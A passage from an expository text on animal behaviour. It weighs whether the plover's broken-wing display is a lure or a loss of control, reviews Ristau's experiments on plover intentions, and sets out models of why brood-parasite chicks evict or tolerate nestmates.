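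The result can also depend heavily on how much a predator loses by chasing. If it lost 1 instead of 3 per chase, chasing would be worthwhile even if every stotting gazelle were fast. Predators would then chase every gazelle that stotted, and stotting would only add to a gazelle's risk, so no gazelle should stot. The same model can therefore predict honest stotting, partly dishonest stotting or none, depending on this loss and whether slow gazelles can stot.

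It would also be hard to distinguish honest stotting from the mixture using the field results on wild dogs. At the mixed equilibrium, predators catch 30 per cent of the stotting gazelles they chase and 50 per cent of the others. An observer would find that stotting gazelles are more likely to escape, as FitzGibbon and Fanshawe did, even though a quarter of the stotting gazelles are bluffing. To detect the bluffing, the observer would need to know how fast each gazelle could run, including those that did not stot.

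## Is the broken-wing display a lure or a loss of control?

A plover that drags a healthy wing appears weaker than it is, and most biologists regard this as a bluff that draws predators away from the nest. In the 1930s, some ornithologists doubted that the bird was bluffing. They thought it was torn between fleeing and staying, and for a moment really couldn't fly.

### Fear against attachment

The American ornithologist Herbert Friedmann argued in 1934 that the display is a loss of control. Swarth (1935), in *Injury-feigning in Nesting Birds*, quotes his conclusion that the behaviour is "a compromise between fear and reproductive emotions". Friedmann thought that fear drives the bird off its nest while attachment to the eggs or young holds it back, and that this conflict stops its muscles from working properly, so it staggers away. As the bird gets further from the nest, fear outweighs attachment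 and it can fly again.

This account explains the flapping, the slow progress and the sudden recovery without assuming that the effect on a fox mattered. It also fits the timing of the display in the killdeer, a common North American plover. Killdeer seldom flutter when their eggs are newly laid but often do when the eggs are well incubated, which makes sense if attachment grows during incubation.

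Later ethologists kept the idea of conflict but wrote about drives instead of emotions. In 1955 K. E. L. Simmons analysed how wading birds react to people in terms of drives to attack, escape and brood. Some details of the displays look like the product of mixed drives. *Nest Defense Behavior of Lesser Golden-Plovers* (Byrkjedal 1989) describes a plover that settled on bare ground as if incubating, and others that went through the motions of feeding while they circled Byrkjedal. Neither act looks like an injury, but the false incubation could also be a lure, because a predator might search for eggs where the bird had sat.

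### Signs of control

The British ornithologist Edward Armstrong objected to the idea that fear paralyses displaying birds, because predators seldom catch them and their movements show control. If fear disabled a plover, foxes should catch displaying plovers quite often.

Records of birds being killed while feigning injury are rare. Brunton (1986), in *Fatal antipredator behavior of a Killdeer*, described what she believed was the first documented case. A red fox came up behind an incubating killdeer, which didn't notice the fox until it was 2 metres away. The killdeer ran a few steps towards the fox in a threat posture, then turned and began to feign injury, and the fox pounced and killed it. Gómez-Serrano and López-López (2017), in *Deceiving predators*, mention three more deaths, all of Kentish plovers, which nest on beaches and salt flats. Kestrels took two and a dog took the other. Carstens,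 in *Avian Deception More Widespread Than Previously Thought*, describes a 2008 case in which a kestrel swooped on a plover that was displaying to a different predator in the vegetation.

The shortage of deaths is weaker evidence than it looks, because most displays people see are reactions to people, who don't attack the bird. A lure also doesn't have to be very safe. In the earlier example of a parent with four young, selection favoured the display as long as it added less than 0.2 to the parent's risk of death. A bird that displayed 20 times in a season would reach that limit if about one display in 90 ended in its death. At that rate, an observer could watch dozens of displays without seeing a bird die.

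The evidence of control is stronger. In *The Broken-Wing Behavior of the Killdeer*, Deane (1944) describes a bird that beat one wing on the ground and waved the other over its back while it watched him. When he followed, it got up, ran about 2 metres and did the same thing again. Another time, both members of a pair were displaying when the male suddenly stopped, ran to the eggs and sat on them while the female carried on, which a bird with seized muscles could hardly do. A fluttering killdeer lies on its belly, from which it can take off, although from a distance it can look as if it has fallen on its back.

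Swarth had a different kind of evidence, from the Galápagos. The native doves there are so tame that they feed at people's feet, and the islands have no native animals that threaten their nests. Yet an incubating dove flutters away from a person as if it were hurt, while frigatebirds and boobies nesting nearby refuse to leave. Swarth couldn't believe the dove was more frightened than they were, and he thought it had inherited the habit from ancestors that needed it. His evidence doesn't settle the matter, because a dove that is tame while feeding might still be frightened on its nest. But if Swarth was right, a display can persist for a long time where it does no good.

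He also pointed out that meadowlarks and juncos usually flush from their nests at very close range and don't feign injury. A defender of the conflict account could answer that fear and attachment are balanced differently in those species. That may be true, but it explains the difference only if somebody can measure the balance without relying on whether the bird flutters.

### How a conflict could become a lure

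The display may have begun as a loss of control even if birds control it today. Suppose an ancestral plover, frightened off its eggs, stumbled and flapped for a few seconds because it had conflicting urges to flee and to stay. Some predators would have chased it, since a struggling bird is an easy meal, and some of those would have missed the eggs. If plovers differed genetically in how they stumbled, those that did it further from the nest, in plainer view or for longer might have left more young. Over many generations, selection could have turned the stumbling into a conspicuous, well-timed display. Ethologists call this process ritualisation and think many animal signals began in a similar way.

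Conflict would then explain how the display originated, and luring predators would be its function. Conflict could also remain part of the mechanism. A modern plover might flutter because two drives clash, if selection had adjusted the drives to clash at a useful time and place.

The lure hypothesis therefore conflicts only with the claim that the flapping is purely a by-product. The table compares the predictions of the two explanations.

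| What to observe | A lure | Only a by-product of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Away from the nest and in the predator's view | At the nest, where both drives are strongest |
| Strength | Greatest when the display saves the most offspring | Greatest when fear and attachment are both high |
| Type of predator | Mainly ground hunters that would chase a bird | Anything that frightens the parent off the nest |
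| Survival of the brood | Better | No better, or worse |

The second prediction doesn't distinguish the two explanations well, because attachment may well be highest when the brood is most valuable. The first and third predictions distinguish them better.

### Where the birds display, and to which predators

In the summer of 1986, Byrkjedal made 97 approaches on foot to 22 lesser golden-plover nests near Churchill, in northern Canada. The birds typically left the nest when he was about 100 metres away, often calling loudly in full view. Males that went on to display began at a median of 17.5 metres from the nest and 25 metres from him. On 16 of the 58 approaches he analysed in detail, the male flew or ran to a place between Byrkjedal and the nest, then displayed off to one side.

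On 63 of his visits, Byrkjedal sat half a metre from the nest for five minutes. A bird that only wanted to escape had already done so. Yet on 27 of the 50 visits when males were incubating, the male came back, began to display about 3 metres from him and moved off again. Some males did this up to 11 times. These repeat performances included more of the elaborate broken-wing displays than the first ones did. None of the females came back in this way, but only 13 of the visits were to incubating females.

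Swarth had seen much the same in semipalmated plovers, which ran a long way from the nest and towards him before they started to flutter. If the display came only from a conflict between the urges to stay at the nest and to flee the intruder, it should be strongest at the nest and fade as the bird moved away. A bird that gets away, returns to the intruder and starts again is much easier to explain as a lure.

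The golden-plovers reacted differently to predators in the air. They squatted flat on the eggs when a jaeger, a gull-like seabird that robs nests, came within about 150 metres. When a harrier came close, they left the nest, flew 100 to 200 metres and stood silently until it had gone. The harrier is the most informative case because the birds were frightened off their eggs, and so presumably felt both fear and attachment, but didn't flutter. Byrkjedal watched only four nests for these reactions, all with males incubating.

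Killdeer make finer distinctions between intruders. Deane found that they displayed 6 to 9 metres from a person but only about 2 metres in front of a dog. When cattle approached, they stayed on the nest and tried to startle them at the last moment. He once saw a killdeer fly up and hit a cow on the muzzle. Cows can easily tread on eggs, but a lure would be useless against them because they don't eat plovers.

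Unlike a silent exit, a lure also has the drawback of showing an experienced observer that a nest is close. Paul Smith, who studies Arctic shorebirds, uses the display to find nests, and in Audubon's *Injury or Illusion?* he wonders why predators haven't learned to do the same. Nobody seems to have a good answer. If foxes did learn to search around a fluttering bird, selection would act against fluttering. Byrkjedal thought that crows and ravens were the most likely animals to exploit conspicuous parents, because they search slowly and are clever. They were scarce on the tundra at Churchill, whereas greater golden-plovers, which live among more of them, are much more secretive. That fits his idea, but he proposed it after seeing the difference.

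### Do parents display more for a more valuable brood?

The earlier model predicted that parents should take more risk when they have more to gain. For a brood of *n*, the gain is *nvb*, where *b* is how much the display improves each offspring's chance of escaping the predator, and *v* is the chance that an offspring that escapes will survive to breed. An egg about to hatch has a higher *v* than one laid yesterday because it has already survived weeks of danger, so defence should increase during incubation.

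Songbird nestlings stay helpless in the nest after hatching, so *b* stays high while *v* keeps rising. Killdeer chicks can soon run and hide, so *b* falls. Dianne Brunton used this difference in a study of killdeer published in 1990. If only the age of the young mattered, parents should have defended their chicks more and more strongly, but if vulnerability mattered, their defence should have declined after hatching.

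Killdeer defence intensified during incubation, peaked around hatching and then declined. Males took greater risks than females, and both sexes used a wider range of behaviour against predators on the ground than against those in the air. The decline after hatching supports the idea that parents respond to how much their defence can achieve. It is weaker evidence against conflicting drives, since a drive to brood might also peak at hatching.

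The researcher's repeated visits could also have caused some of the rise during incubation. Knight and Temple (1986), in *Why Does Intensity of Avian Nest Defense Increase During the Nesting Cycle?*, suggested that parents lose their fear of a person who keeps coming to the nest and leaving without doing any harm, and that each departure in effect rewards them for defending.

Knight and Temple tested this on American robins and red-winged blackbirds by visiting some nests once and others every three days. At nests visited once, the stage of breeding explained at most 9 per cent of the variation in any measure of defence. At nests visited repeatedly, defence clearly increased. When the young were 9 to 12 days old, parents at the repeatedly visited nests dived at or struck the intruder 1,244 times, while parents at the other nests dived 21 times and never struck. These species attack predators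 and don't feign injury, so the result may not apply to plovers. Such learning also wouldn't explain why killdeer defended less after hatching.

Two plover studies found no increase in display or defence during incubation. At Churchill, Byrkjedal found no significant change in golden-plovers' displays with the date or the time since laying. Gómez-Serrano and López-López analysed one randomly chosen approach to each of 225 Kentish plover nests and found an almost zero correlation between defence and nest age in both sexes. So the evidence that parents display more boldly for older eggs is mixed.

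### Do more broods survive?

If the display is a lure, it should save eggs or chicks. This prediction matters most for function, and it is also the hardest to test, because researchers can't control which plovers display.

Byrkjedal (1987), in *Antipredator Behavior and Breeding Success in Greater Golden-Plover and Eurasian Dotterel*, compared nests whose owners behaved differently. He worked over seven summers on a mountain plateau in Norway, with himself as the approaching predator. (A stuffed fox drew the same reactions.) Because he found most nests some time after laying, he couldn't simply count how many survived, since nests that failed early were less likely to be in his sample. He used the loss per day instead. If predators rob *k* nests in a total of *t* nest-days of observation, the estimated chance of surviving an incubation of *D* days is

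(1 − *k*/*t*)^*D*.

Predators robbed 16 dotterel nests in 630.5 nest-days, for example, which gives a survival of about 53 per cent over 25 days.

Nests had higher estimated survival when the parent displayed on the ground than when it only flew off awkwardly. The figures were 54 per cent against 27 per cent for golden-plovers, and 88 per cent against 2 per cent for dotterels. Dotterel nests also did better with stationary displays (82 per cent) than with moving ones (58 per cent). The lure hypothesis predicts this order, because a bird on the ground looks easier to catch than one in the air, and a stationary bird looks easier still.

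But the golden-plover comparison is based on 20 nests and the dotterel comparison on 17. A single nest robbed after one week of observation would be enough to produce the 2 per cent figure, because (1 − 1/7)^25 is about 0.02.

Byrkjedal also found that nests survived better when the parent sometimes slipped away unseen, without displaying, while he was still a long way off. Dotterel nests where he recorded this at least once had an estimated survival of 79 per cent, compared with 51 per cent where the parent always sat tight and displayed at the last moment. The difference in golden-plovers was smaller, at 30 per cent against 21 per cent. The display may therefore be a fallback for a bird that has noticed the predator too late to leave quietly. If so, simply comparing birds that display with birds that don't could make displaying look harmful.

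The Kentish plover study is much larger. Gómez-Serrano and López-López monitored nests on three beaches in eastern Spain between 1993 and 2008, apart from a gap of several years. One of them walked straight towards the nest from 150 metres away, stood beside it for two minutes and scored each parent from 0 to 6. A parent scored 0 if it was absent or left early and stayed away, 3 or 4 for different kinds of alarm call, 5 for a moving distraction display and 6 for a stationary one. Females averaged 1.85 and males 1.40. Females gave stationary displays at about 12 per cent of nests, and males at less than 1 per cent.

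Nests with bolder females survived better. The best statistical model used each female's highest score and gave a coefficient of 0.52 per point. On the log-odds scale usual for such models, each extra point multiplies the odds of surviving a given day by *e*^0.52, or about 1.7. One more point would raise a nest's daily chance of survival from 96 per cent to about 97.6 per cent. Over the 31 days that a nest can last, overall survival would rise from 28 per cent to 47 per cent.

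That would be a very large benefit if the display caused it, but there are several reasons for doubt. A nest that lasts longer gives the researcher more chances to record a high score. If a female gives a full distraction display on one approach in five, the chance of seeing at least one is 36 per cent over two approaches and 74 per cent over six. Longer nest survival could therefore raise a female's highest score, rather than stronger displays improving survival. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model with the female's *average* score also fitted far better than a model without any behaviour.

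Differences in parental quality are a more serious problem. Healthy, experienced birds may defend boldly and also choose safer sites, sit more steadily and notice danger sooner. Desertion accounted for 36 per cent of nest failures, compared with 45 per cent for predation. A bird that is close to deserting will probably score low for defence, and its nest will then fail without any predator coming near it.

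The female's displays probably can't account for most of the difference in egg survival. The main predators on these beaches were yellow-legged gulls and mammals, especially hedgehogs. Plovers seldom use distraction displays against birds, and hedgehogs hunt mostly at night, when the male is usually on the eggs. Yet the female's daytime score best predicted survival. Her displays may still save some eggs from dogs and other daytime visitors.

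Differences between sites can mislead in the same way. Nests in sheltered places survived better than exposed ones, and the parents there also defended more. Females scored above 2 on 39 per cent of approaches at sheltered nests and 25 per cent at exposed nests. Gómez-Serrano and López-López included shelter, habitat and beach in their model, which accounts for those differences but not for unrecorded ones, such as how many hedgehogs live behind a particular dune. A more direct test than any of these scores would be to watch what real foxes and dogs do when a plover flutters in front of them, and whether they then find the eggs.

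### The display in 52 families

Comparing species avoids some of these difficulties, because researchers can test whether the display has evolved where a lure would be useful. De Framond and colleagues matched each of the 285 species known to perform the display with a close relative for which they found no record of it. They tested whether 16 features of the birds' ecology and life history were associated with the display, using a statistical method that allows for shared ancestry. Without that allowance, ten related plover species that inherited the display from one ancestor would count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

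Only about one in five of the species were shorebirds. The scattered distribution suggests that the display evolved several times. This fits the idea that it began as a conflict movement, since almost any nesting bird could make such movements.

Eight of the 16 features were associated with the display.

| Feature | Expected in displaying species | Found in displaying species |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | High | High |
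| Cover over the nest | Little | Little |
| Incubation period | Short | Short |
| Parents that incubate | One | One |
| Vegetation | Open | Dense |
| Chicks at hatching | Well developed | Helpless |
| Mobbing of predators | No | Yes |
| Broods in a season | One | Several |

Four of the eight matched the predictions of de Framond and colleagues, which is no better than chance. But some predictions were better tests of the lure hypothesis than others, and the associations varied in strength. Those with chick development and mobbing narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the team kept them because it had set a looser one of 10 per cent.

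Latitude and nest cover fit the lure hypothesis best. A predator that hunts by sight is more likely to find an exposed nest, so the parent has more reason to draw it away. The model gave a 34 per cent chance of displaying for species whose ranges stay within 30 degrees of the equator, and 60 per cent for those that reach 50 to 80 degrees. The team chose the sample so that half the species display, so these figures are useful only for comparison. Nests are safer overall at high latitudes, but de Framond and colleagues prefer Armstrong's explanation that displays are more common there because more of the ground predators hunt by day and can see them.

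Shorter incubation and incubation by one parent also fit, though less directly. Incubation tends to be short in species that lose many nests to predators, and a lone parent may be less able to drive off a predator.

Some of the failed predictions barely weaken the case for a lure. The team expected well-developed chicks mainly because shorebirds have them and are famous for the display. Brunton's killdeer study suggests the opposite, since a lure helps chicks more when they can't run away. The result for dense vegetation is harder to explain, because Armstrong had argued that parents in the open see predators early enough to leave and display elsewhere. In Norway, however, dotterels displayed only when Byrkjedal came within 5 metres before they left the nest. Predators might surprise parents at close range more often in dense cover.

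Species that raise several broods a season were more likely to display, although a parent that can breed again the same season should risk less for its present brood. In many of these species one parent incubates alone, which may explain the result. Clutch size, clutch weight and lifespan had no detectable association with the display. The comparison therefore supports a link between the display and the kind of predator much better than a link with the value of the brood.

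All of this depends on who has seen the display and written it down. The literature supplied 225 species, and a survey of ornithologists and birdwatchers added 61 that it had missed. Clinton Francis, one of the team, told Audubon that others are probably missing because nobody described them in English anywhere the team could find. Suppose that 40 per cent of species display in the tropics and 40 per cent display elsewhere, but that people have recorded 80 per cent of the displaying species outside the tropics and only 40 per cent of those inside. The records would then show the display in 32 per cent of species outside the tropics and 16 per cent inside, even though the true rates were the same. Nest cover could produce a similar bias, because people find exposed nests more easily and so disturb more of the parents.

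The team repeated the analysis without tropical species, which are the least studied, and the link with latitude remained. It also repeated the analysis using only species whose clutch size or egg measurements are known, reasoning that somebody must have walked up to the nest and would have set off any display. Every association except the one with mobbing held up. This second check is weakened, though, because a visit doesn't always set off a display. Byrkjedal saw the parent slip away without displaying at least once at 37 per cent of his golden-plover nests and 54 per cent of his dotterel nests, so a person could easily have counted the eggs of either species without seeing the display.

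## Does the displaying bird mean to lead the predator away?

Even if the broken-wing display evolved because it leads predators away from nests, a plover fluttering in front of a fox may not want the fox to follow. The bird could have an urge to flutter without any aim, as Dennett supposed, or it could have an aim and pursue it with a movement that evolved for some other reason. Counting surviving eggs therefore can't show what the bird wants.

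In field experiments published in 1991, Carolyn Ristau, who had worked in Griffin's laboratory, tried to find out whether the displaying bird means to lead the predator away. According to *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context* (Veit, 2025), her interest began at a workshop where Dennett asserted that birds feigning injury are simply performing innate responses.

### Wanting an outcome and wanting a belief

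Dennett sorted explanations of behaviour by how much thought they attribute to the animal. A zero-order explanation attributes none, so an intruder near the nest sets off the display much as pepper sets off a sneeze. In a first-order explanation, the bird wants something to happen, such as a fox moving away from the eggs. In a second-order explanation, the bird has wants or beliefs about another animal's mind, and might want the fox to *believe* that the bird's wing is broken. *Exorcising Grice's ghost* applies the same scheme to animal signals, where first-order intentionality means that the signaller intends to produce a response in the receiver. A plover with only first-order intentionality could mislead a fox without understanding that foxes have beliefs.

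Researchers usually choose between such explanations using Morgan's canon, named after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. Under this principle, they shouldn't explain a behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it equally well. The canon puts the burden of proof on the person who proposes the higher process, but it doesn't show that the simpler explanation is true. Each of Ristau's results therefore needs comparing with the simplest rule that could produce it without the bird having a goal.

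### What the plovers did when people came near

Ristau worked with piping plovers and Wilson's plovers, small shorebirds that nest on open sand. In the display experiments, a person walked near the eggs or chicks, sometimes following a displaying bird. An observer filmed from further away, and both recorded spoken descriptions of what they saw. Real encounters with raccoons would have been better, but people rarely see such encounters, and a remote-controlled stuffed raccoon didn't work well on the beach.

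Ristau (1993), in *Cognitive Ethology*, gives three criteria for purposeful behaviour. The bird should usually move in a direction that would lead the intruder away, it should watch the intruder, and it should change what it does if the intruder doesn't follow.

In 44 of 45 displays, a person who followed the bird to where it stopped would have ended up further from the eggs or young. (This figure is from Ristau's 2025 account. In 1993 she gave 44 of 45 as the number of displays in front of the person rather than behind.) The simplest rule that would produce this result is "flutter away from the nest". The strength of the evidence depends on where the person was standing. If the person is 3 metres from the nest and the bird stops 10 metres from it, the bird leads the person away whichever direction it takes. The test is hard to pass only when the person starts further from the nest than the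 bird does. The rule "flutter away from the intruder" explains the result less well, because it would send a bird that was between the person and the nest back towards its eggs.

Before displaying, the birds walked, ran or flew to a new position. In all 13 cases in which the bird flew, it landed closer to the person, and in 11 it was also closer to the centre of the person's field of view. If the birds had been equally likely to land nearer or further away, the chance of all 13 landing nearer would have been about 1 in 8,000. This is strong evidence that the birds weren't only trying to escape, and Byrkjedal saw some golden-plovers move between him and the nest in a similar way. But a bird following the rule "get close to the front of the intruder, then flutter" would do the same, and selection could easily have favoured that rule, since a display is useless if the predator doesn't see it.

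A displaying bird often turned its head sharply back over its shoulder, with an eye towards the person, which suggests that it was watching. This is weak evidence that the bird meant to lead the person away, because any animal close to something dangerous has reason to keep it in sight. Watching matters mainly because a bird that didn't watch couldn't adjust its display.

Ristau's most informative result came from the 31 cases in which the person didn't follow the plover. In 17 of them the bird stopped displaying and approached the person again, on foot or in the air. In nine it carried on displaying or displayed more intensely. In three it flew to its chicks, in one it went elsewhere, and one case was unclear. The person followed in only five cases, and the bird never came back towards them in any of these. If following made no difference, the chance of seeing no returns in those five cases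 would be about 3 per cent, given 17 returns in all 36 cases.

A convulsion that runs its course once triggered wouldn't produce this difference, but a slightly more complex rule would: "display where the intruder can see you; if the gap widens, approach and repeat". A bird using this rule would return when the person stays put but not when the person follows, because the gap widens only in the first case. To explain the nine birds that carried on displaying, the rule needs a small addition, such as "flutter harder while the intruder is still near".

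All of these figures count displays rather than individual birds. Several displays from one bold plover aren't independent, so the true odds of getting such results by luck are higher than calculated.

### Learning which person is dangerous

In Ristau's "safe-dangerous" experiment, two people in different clothes took turns walking past an incubating plover. They used the same path, 12 to 32 metres from the dunes where the nest was, and walked at similar speeds. Ristau usually ran pretests to check that the bird didn't already react more to one of them. Then the "dangerous" person turned off the path, walked straight to the nest and hovered over it. They did this about twice for each bird, and never more than four times.

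Both people then walked past at the original distance again. The plovers were more aroused by the one who had approached the nest, and if the observations were independent, the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 31.23, *p* < 0.001).

Both intruders were people, so a fixed list of innate enemies can't explain this, but it could result from the birds becoming more alarmed by anything that looks like something that once came close. Ristau acknowledges that conditioned fear might be the explanation, and that she doesn't know whether plovers have any concept of danger. The experiment measured how the birds reacted to a person walking by, so it is evidence that they can learn who is a threat, but not that they want a threat to follow them.

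Experience does seem to affect plovers outside experiments. Those on Metompkin Island, a remote barrier island off Virginia, reacted to people much more readily than those on busy Long Island beaches. One plover that had already lost some of its eggs left its nest when a dog came along the shore and flew just ahead of it. The dog chased the bird into the sea, and the plover circled back to its nest. It did the same on another day, when the dog didn't go in as far. A dog chasing a bird just ahead of it along a beach could easily end up in the water without the bird planning it, although the story does suggest a plan.

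### A goal or a list of rules?

A few rules describe the display in these experiments. The bird gets in front of the intruder, flutters away from the nest while looking back, and returns if the gap between them widens. A simple robot could follow these rules. The display is more than a reflex, because the bird responds to what the intruder has just done, but none of the rules requires the bird to represent the intruder being somewhere else.

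Ristau thought the plovers were trying to lead intruders away, but she didn't claim that they plan as people do. She placed behaviour on a continuum from reflexive but goal-oriented acts to human planning. The philosopher Stieg (2011), in *The Intentionality of Plover Cognitive States*, supports her view and goes further. He argues that if talk of beliefs and wants is just a useful way to predict behaviour, it is as warranted for plovers as for people who behave similarly. If it refers to real states inside the animal, he thinks the complexity and flexibility of the plovers' behaviour still justify it. This second argument is harder to accept than the first, because a feedback rule can also produce complex, flexible behaviour.

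The rules are harder to defend when they have to explain everything plovers do. In one series of experiments, piping plovers gave the broken-wing display in only 40 per cent of direct approaches to the nest. In many of the others they kept silent and low, paused in hollows or just watched. A threshold for displaying could produce this variation, but the threshold would have to depend on something. Another rule would be needed to explain how plovers learn about particular people.

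When researchers played recordings of chicks' distress calls, one parent plover flew back and forth over the loudspeaker for more than 15 minutes, then flew straight to a place where a loudspeaker had played calls a few days earlier and searched there. This is hard to explain unless the bird remembered where it had heard the calls. It was a single observation, and it involved a search for a chick rather than a response to a predator. Still, if a plover can remember where a missing chick might be, it is more plausible that it can represent where it wants a fox to go.

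Bekoff (1995), in *Cognitive Ethology and the Explanation of Nonhuman Animal Behavior*, complains that critics apply parsimony one case at a time and miss that a single mental explanation might account for more of the data. This is a fair criticism of a list that grows with every new result. But the displays don't clearly meet Bennett's unity condition, a version of which he applies to beliefs in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990). They all involve a person nearby and a gap that widens or doesn't, so the situations may not look different enough to the bird.

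Bekoff also quotes Ristau saying that thinking about the birds' purposes led her to experiments nobody else had done. That seems true, and it is a good reason to think about purposes when planning fieldwork. But a false hypothesis can also suggest a good experiment. Researchers don't need to mention wants to ask whether a bird comes back when nobody follows it. This supports the view of the psychologist Charles Snowdon, whom Bekoff also quotes, that researchers can study animals' abilities without mental vocabulary.

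An experiment could separate the goal from the rule by having the person ignore the bird and walk away from the nest, so that the gap widens when the display is no longer needed. A plover following the rule should come back and flutter again, whereas one that wants the person to leave should let them go. The experiment would need to compare people leaving with people heading for the eggs at the same speed and distance from the bird, because a bird could also follow a rule about how far the intruder is from the nest, which would be much closer to a goal.

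The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson favour a stricter test, in which an action stops producing its usual result. Like the animals in Hurley's example, chicks in an experiment by Wayne Hershberger kept approaching food even though this usually failed. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that the chicks still reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. To test plovers this way, a person would walk towards the nest whenever the bird fluttered and retreat whenever it stopped. A bird that wanted the person gone, and could learn what its display was doing, should eventually stop fluttering. But a bird that kept fluttering might only be slow to learn, so that result would be hard to interpret. The test would also require many intrusions at the nests of a threatened species.

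In *Intentional communication*, Ben Mocha and Burkart (2021) found similar problems throughout the field. They report that researchers define the signs of first-order intentional signalling inconsistently, often test for them without a statistical comparison with control conditions, and have trouble publishing negative results. They propose 20 criteria to address these problems. Ristau could use the people who followed as a natural control for the birds' returns, but there were only five such cases.

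### Does the bird want to be believed?

Ristau's experiment on gaze comes closest to testing for second-order intentionality. Two people in different clothes took turns walking past the nest, 15 to 25 metres from the dunes, and each sat down for a while just before drawing level with the nest. One looked towards the dunes and the other out to sea. Plovers stayed off the nest for longer when the person looked towards the dunes.

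Veit thinks this fits recent evidence that some birds are acutely aware of others' mental states. But the simplest rule that would explain the behaviour is "stay off the nest while a face points this way". Ristau points out that the direction of the head and body also differed between the two people, so the birds needn't have used the eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* describes the general difficulty that an animal usually has to judge what another knows or sees from visible evidence, and can learn to respond to that evidence without attributing any mental state.

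Even if plovers know what people can see, that doesn't mean they want people to believe something false. The display experiments suggest that they don't. A bird that wanted an intruder to believe its wing was broken should avoid flying normally in plain view. Yet plovers flew towards the person before displaying, and when nobody followed, they often walked or flew back normally to start again. Ristau, who is open to the idea that a plover thinks the intruder believes it is injured, finds this perplexing. Perhaps predators that see the bird fly normally don't conclude that it is uninjured, so the display still works. But then the bird is behaving just as it would if it had no idea that predators have beliefs.

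A better test would use two intruders who behave identically but should have different beliefs about whether the bird is injured. One would have watched it land unhurt a minute earlier, while the other was behind a dune. A plover that took their beliefs into account should display more readily to the person who hadn't seen it fly.

### Plovers and pathological complexity

Ristau returned to these experiments in 2025, in an essay on the philosopher Walter Veit's theory of consciousness. In *The role of consciousness in adaptive behaviour* (2024), Veit argues that the function of consciousness is to help animals respond to "pathological complexity", his term for the difficulty of the trade-offs that an animal faces over its life.

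Ristau lists the decisions a piping plover faces during its life. A parent has to decide whether to chase a neighbour off its territory, since doing so leaves its eggs exposed. Young birds have to time their first migration and choose which birds to fly with. When a falcon appears, plovers crouch. Some other shorebirds take off, which is usually worse because falcons tend to catch birds in the air. Ristau presents the experiments as evidence of abilities that would help in such a life, and suggests that the flexible use of the display points to conscious control. Veit agrees, and predicts that plovers will turn out to understand other minds much better than people have assumed.

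The new interpretation doesn't make the old results stronger. When life is difficult, selection favours birds that cope well, whether they consciously weigh up options or follow good rules. Calling each point where a plover could act differently a decision also assumes part of the answer, since a bird can follow a rule such as "crouch when you see a falcon" without deliberating. The philosopher Christian de Weerd, one of the critics to whom Veit has replied, makes a similar objection to the theory as a whole. He accepts that animals facing complicated trade-offs need some way to evaluate their options, but argues that the evaluation could be unconscious, and that evidence about how animals live can't show whether it is.

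Yoerg and Kamil (1991) raised a related worry in the volume that contained the plover experiments. They called it "impractical and unproductive" to define the field as the study of animals' mental experiences, because that centres it on conscious events nobody can observe. Ristau questions how Veit's theory could be tested, since a test would mean comparing species that have more consciousness with species that have less or none, and she doesn't see how anyone could establish that a species has none. Veit admits this is a serious problem. He hopes comparing the lives of modern animals with those of animals in the Cambrian period, over 480 million years ago, will help with doubtful cases such as insects and snails, but that comparison can't test the theory unless researchers can tell separately which animals were conscious.

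## What does a cuckoo chick gain by evicting its nestmates?

Researchers have mostly debated what eviction achieves rather than the cuckoo chick's aims. The usual explanation, which goes back to Charles Darwin in 1859, is that a lone chick doesn't have to share its food.

Parent birds bring more food when more chicks are begging, but this explanation treats the food supply as fixed. A cuckoo that evicts four nestmates loses the extra food their begging would have brought, so it gains only if they would have eaten more than that.

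### Nestmates that attract food

Brown-headed cowbirds are North American brood parasites whose chicks don't evict. In *Brood parasitic cowbird nestlings use host young to procure resources*, Kilner, Madden and Hauber (2004) studied them in the nests of eastern phoebes, whose chicks are much smaller. Phoebes brought more food to nests with a cowbird and two phoebe chicks than to nests with only a cowbird. In the shared nests, the cowbird took most of the food and grew faster than lone cowbirds. Kilner and colleagues concluded that cowbirds tolerate host chicks because they benefit from sharing the nest.

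In about a third of the bird species that rely entirely on other birds to raise their young, including cowbirds, the chicks don't kill their nestmates. Anyone who explains eviction by competition for food therefore has to say why competition hasn't made cowbirds evict too.

Gloag, Tuero and colleagues, in *The economics of nestmate killing in avian brood parasites*, built a model that gives an answer. Suppose that one parasite chick shares a nest with *N* host chicks. Let *b* be how strongly its begging stimulates the parents, compared with the begging of one host chick. Let *c* be how good it is at getting the food once a parent arrives, again compared with one host chick. If *P* is the most food the parents can bring and *m* is how readily they respond to begging, they deliver *P*(1 − *e*^(−*m*(*N* + *b*))). Each extra beggar adds less than the one before. The parasite gets a share of 1/(1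 + *N*/*c*), so its intake is

*F* = *P*(1 − *e*^(−*m*(*N* + *b*))) / (1 + *N*/*c*).

Adding a nestmate increases both the total food delivered and the number of chicks that share it. The table gives *F* as a percentage of *P* for four invented parasites, with *m* set at 0.5, as in Gloag and colleagues' main examples.

| Parasite chick | *b* | *c* | Intake alone | Intake with two host chicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
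| Like a host chick | 1 | 1 | 39% | 26% |
| Strong competitor | 1 | 4 | 39% | 52% |
| Very effective beggar | 4 | 1 | 86% | 32% |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 86% | 63% |

A parasite that is just like a host chick does better alone. If it begs no better than a host chick but wins far more of the food, it does better with nestmates, as cowbirds do among phoebes. If it stimulates the parents as much as four host chicks would, it does better alone even if it also competes well, because the parents are already bringing most of the food they can and nestmates would prompt them to bring little more.

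Gloag and colleagues tested the idea in Argentina on shiny cowbirds, which parasitise more than 200 species. They chose the house wren, a host much smaller than the cowbird, and the chalk-browed mockingbird, a larger one. In both hosts' nests, some cowbird chicks grew up alone, while others grew up with three or four wren chicks or with two mockingbird chicks.

Both hosts brought more food to the mixed broods, but only the cowbirds raised with wrens benefited. At eight days old, these cowbirds weighed about 37 grams and the wrens about 11. The cowbirds got more food and grew faster than lone cowbirds. Cowbirds raised with mockingbirds weighed about 30 grams and the mockingbirds about 43, and lone cowbirds were fed almost twice as often as the cowbirds in these mixed broods. Excluding predation, six of the 14 cowbirds raised with mockingbirds died, while all 14 lone cowbirds survived.

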